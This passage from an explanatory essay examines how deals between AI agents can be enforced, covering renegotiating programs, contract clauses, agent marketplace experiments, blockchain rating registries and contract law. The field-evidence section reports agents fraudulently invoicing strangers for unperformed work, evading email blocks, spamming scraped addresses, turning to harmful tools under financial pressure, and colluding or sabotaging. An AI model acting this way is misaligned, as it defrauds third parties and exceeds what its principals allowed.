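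The solution is to build renegotiation into the programs. Each program has a default plan and checks whether the other is also built to renegotiate. If so, it works out what the two defaults would produce together. If the result is wasteful and both programs select the same improvement, they play that instead. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. Here both could select the third slot.

They might name different improvements, though, which would bring back the original problem. In a more flexible version, each program lists every outcome it would accept and can change the list depending on the other program. A common rule then picks an outcome that is on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each side should accept enough outcomes to guarantee both sides at least the smallest payoff they could get without waste. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 each, so the programs avoid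 missing the meeting altogether but may still settle for the third slot. The proof assumes that neither side expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, for example by making tougher demands.

Forgiveness weakens deterrence in a repeated deal because a mill that cheats already has its gain when it asks for a fresh start. Renegotiation between the programs doesn't weaken deterrence this way, because they settle everything before anyone acts, when no one has yet gained from cheating.

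The parties must be sure that the program they read is the one that will run. The method for checking the Airlock's software might establish this. Language model agents fit the theory poorly, because nobody can reliably predict an agent's choices by reading its model, and what an agent says about its plans doesn't bind it. A firm could instead let its agent handle the negotiation and give a short, readable program control over the final move. Kalai and colleagues and DiGiovanni and colleagues support their designs with proofs, not experiments on language model agents.

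### Terms that both sides may want to drop

With any of these designs, the parties have to decide whether to allow cancellation by mutual consent. If they allow it, no party can break the deal alone, but they can still agree to renegotiate it. If they don't, they may have to carry out terms that have become wasteful.

Suppose the supplier has posted a deposit of 20, and one week its cost rises to 25, while the unit is worth only 20 to the buyer. At the price of 10, the supplier loses 15 if it delivers and 20 if it refuses, so it delivers, and the two sides together lose 5. If they could cancel the delivery, the buyer would accept any payment above the 10 it would gain from the unit, and the supplier would pay up to 15.

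But the same freedom would make the binding option in the aquarium sale useless, because the buyer could let it lapse and then offer 1. The cases differ because the injured party in the first, the buyer of the 20-point unit, can still demand delivery and will give up that right only for full compensation. The seller of the adapted aquarium unit has no such right, so it accepts whatever it can get.

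Several kinds of terms fall between a deal that the parties can always cancel and one they can never cancel. A contingency clause specifies in advance when the terms should change. For example, it might let the supplier skip any delivery by paying the buyer 10, after which trade continues. The supplier delivers whenever its cost is below 20 and pays otherwise, which eliminates the waste without renegotiation. Nobody has to verify the supplier's cost, but the parties have to know how much a missed delivery costs the buyer. If they set the payment too low, the supplier will skip deliveries worth making. Other contingencies need evidence, such as the visa refusal that triggers a refund in the travel contract. Someone must also think of the clause beforehand, and none of the contracts that agents wrote in ContractSim contained one.

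The parties can instead give an outsider a stake in the original terms, so that the two firms can't cancel them between themselves. Suppose the aquarium must pay 16 to a third party if it buys the adapted unit at any price other than 15. Even if it got the unit for nothing, it would keep only 22 − 16 = 6, compared with 22 − 15 = 7 if it used the option, so it pays the 15.

However, they may be able to buy off the third party, which receives nothing if the option works as intended. The aquarium could offer it 1 to waive the charge, pay the seller 1 and keep 20. The third party therefore needs its own reason to refuse, such as a reputation with other clients, and it must be able to detect a secret sale. The charge can also block a sale that everyone should want. If the adapted unit turned out to be worth only 12 to the aquarium, neither the option price nor a new price plus the charge would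 be worth paying, and the unit would go to waste.

Limits on amendment delay changes to the terms without preventing them. Suppose the mill and the bakery follow the grim trigger, and changes take effect only after two weeks' notice. Even if the bakery always forgives, a mill that cheats will face two weeks of mutual defection, which deters it if δ is at least about 0.618. By Asheim's argument, the parties can't safely resume cooperating early, while the old plan is still in force. One week's notice would be too short, because the mill gains 1 by cheating, and avoiding a lost week that comes a week later is worth slightly less than 1 to it.

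The delay also applies to honest requests. A mill that loses $400 every Monday after a bad harvest would lose $800 before relief began. The contract could delay only changes to penalties and let prices change at once, but the bakery could then forgive a fine by paying more for the next load of flour.

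## Field evidence: agent markets, their records and the law

Agents have traded real goods and money, but mostly in single deals. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows agents representing two firms through a long series of real trades in which either could cheat. The existing evidence comes from marketplaces inside one company, businesses that agents ran for a few days, and public registers of agents' ratings.

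### Markets inside one company

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified marketplace for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employee again. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

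The agents could not break a deal because they only agreed the terms. The employees met afterwards and exchanged the goods themselves. An employee could in principle have refused to hand over a snowboard, but Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges would go ahead, and the other person was a colleague. One pair of agents arranged a free day out with an employee's dog, in a conversation full of invented details about the agents' own lives, and the people involved went through with the outing.

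Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair. A principal that can't tell when its agent has sold an item for too little probably also won't notice if the agent accepts too little to settle a breach.

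In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and sent an agent to find them another. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books the way its owner did 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and less because of how they traded. Because each person had only one book to trade, participants had little future business to protect.

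Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, too, telling agents to bargain aggressively had made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices. In ContractSim, however, a sentence or two in the prompt sharply reduced breaches. These findings are compatible because an instruction can't supply the skill needed to haggle well, but it can influence whether an agent decides to pay the last bill, which is mostly what paying it requires.

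### Agents left to run a business

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its service providers blocked them. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. The experimenters voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and sent so much spam that one user started a public thread to complain.

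The strangers had never agreed to anything, so these agents weren't reneging. But in the Qwen episode, an agent was actually punished and responded to the punishment. The block stopped the emails but didn't make Qwen more honest, because it could move to a service that hadn't blocked it yet. An agent could also have gained very little from a good reputation, because the run ended after three days.

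Longer runs have mostly been simulations. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain of small businesses run by agents. Ordinary coordination failures made businesses lose money, and many went bankrupt. Financial pressure could then lead an agent to use different tools to recover its losses, including harmful ones such as dark web activities. The study is about crime rather than broken contracts, but a business close to bankruptcy also has little future trade to lose by reneging.

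Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. A standing order between two firms requires agents to treat each other as such peers.

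### A public register of agents

The best public data on agents' reputations comes from blockchains. Ethereum's ERC-8004 is a standard that lets agents from different organizations find each other and decide whom to trust. One of its three registries gives each agent an identity, another collects feedback from clients, and the third is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The third registry was not yet running on any of these blockchains. In the table, "apparent duplicates" are reviewers that the researchers linked through a shared source of money.

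| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers that are apparent duplicates | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing duplicates' reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

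Most of the registered agents are placeholders, and the address that registers an agent may not reveal who runs it. For example, one account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses.

An identity in this system is also a token that its owner can transfer. Feedback is attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the token gets the record too. A cheat that has ruined its record can therefore buy an identity with a better one, if someone will sell it, instead of starting again as a distrusted newcomer.

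### What the ratings are worth

Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, even without having dealt with it. An owner can get around this rule by opening a second wallet. The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but reviewers almost never filled it in, and most had no payment to report. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent even one payment of the type that x402, a payment system for software, uses for digital dollars.

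To find duplicates, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet first got its money. Shared funding alone doesn't prove shared ownership, since an exchange or platform can fund the wallets of many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also looked automated, because they moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels.

The registry's own summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 recorded revenue rather than opinions. Posting a rating there cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

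Among agents that also had other feedback, reviews from duplicate reviewers raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A bad score may therefore be due more to an agent's enemies than to its conduct.

The standard warns that unfiltered averages are easy to manipulate. It asks users of the ratings to choose which reviewers to count, and leaves outside services to work out which are reliable. But a bakery's agent that has no information about a mill usually has none about the mill's reviewers either. The researchers recommend requiring each rating to refer to a real payment or task, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each address. The first change would help less without the second, because an owner could still use a second wallet to buy from its own agent.

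An earlier analysis on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found little evidence that agents systematically rated one another. Most feedback came from ordinary outside accounts, though an agent can control such an account too. The analysis also found that agents with more blockchain activity tended to have better adjusted ratings. This is mildly encouraging, but it could be because good ratings bring an agent more work or because busy agents collect more praise.

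Neither analysis shows that a record deters reneging. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* does not establish whether manipulated scores affected anyone's business. The ratings also don't include the terms of the deals, so even an honest low score may mean that an agent did poor work without breaking any promise. A proper test would measure whether agents lose trade after a proven breach, and whether they keep their promises more often when partners can see their records.

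### Whose deal it is

A trader that can't rely on ratings may still be able to sue the agent's principal. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. So a mill can't get out of a price its agent agreed to merely because nobody at the mill approved it.

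The law is less clear on when a principal can escape a deal because its agent made a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them the next day. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke the exchange's contract. The mistake would have mattered if the winning side had known about it. Since a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the court asked what its programmer had known. Those programs always gave the same output for the same input, but a language model can accept terms that nobody at the firm considered, so its programmer's state of mind would be a poorer guide.

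Legal recourse also depends on finding the principal and on having enough at stake. The bakery knows where the mill is, and a missed Monday delivery is worth $5,000. A buyer that has paid 70 cents to an anonymous wallet can't practically sue.

### When the new price is binding

Courts have long had to separate honest renegotiation from hold-up. Under the traditional common-law rule, a promise of extra pay for work already owed isn't binding, because the person promising gets nothing new in return. In *Alaska Packers' Association v Domenico* (1902), fishermen signed on in San Francisco, then refused to work in Alaska unless they got more money. The company's superintendent couldn't find replacements and agreed, but the court later refused to enforce the raise.

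This rule protects the bakery that has built a silo, but it would also cancel relief that both sides sensibly agreed on after a bad harvest. American law has therefore relaxed it for sales of goods. Under section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a change to a sales contract can bind both parties even if one gets nothing in return, but they must act in good faith. Under the official comment, a market shift that turns a contract into a loss is a legitimate reason for a change, but a change that one side extorts is not allowed. If the mill's costs really have risen to $540 a tonne, it could get an enforceable price increase. Inventing the cost increase would be bad faith, though the bakery would have to prove it. The agents' messages, if they survive, would at least show what the mill's agent claimed.

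A party can also undo a change that it accepted under economic duress. *Austin Instrument v Loral* (1971) involved a supplier much like the opportunistic mill. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy, and Austin, which supplied gear parts, stopped delivering until Loral agreed to higher prices. Loral asked ten other manufacturers, but none could deliver in time, so it agreed to the increase and sued afterwards. New York's highest court let Loral recover the extra money.

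To succeed, a party generally has to show that the other made a wrongful threat, such as threatening to break the contract, and that it had no reasonable alternative. It must also object promptly once the pressure ends. The bakery with the silo might fail because it could buy flour elsewhere and sue the mill for the difference. It might also fail if its agent approved the new price without protest and paid it for months before a manager noticed.

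### Changes that nobody contests

These rules help a party that was forced into new terms, but they do little to keep a punishment in place when both sides want to drop it. In *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration* (1919), Judge Benjamin Cardozo explained that parties who make a contract can also unmake it, and that a clause forbidding changes can itself be changed. Parties can require signed, written amendments, but two agents could meet that requirement in seconds.

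The binding option in the aquarium sale has the same problem, because a court would probably enforce a new sale at a lower price. The seller could hardly claim duress, since the buyer was entitled not to use the option and a threat not to buy is not normally wrongful.

Courts can even weaken a punishment that the parties want. American courts won't enforce a sum fixed in advance for breach if it is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual harm. If a supplier forfeits a deposit of 20 over a missed delivery that cost the buyer only 10, it might be able to sue to recover part of the deposit.
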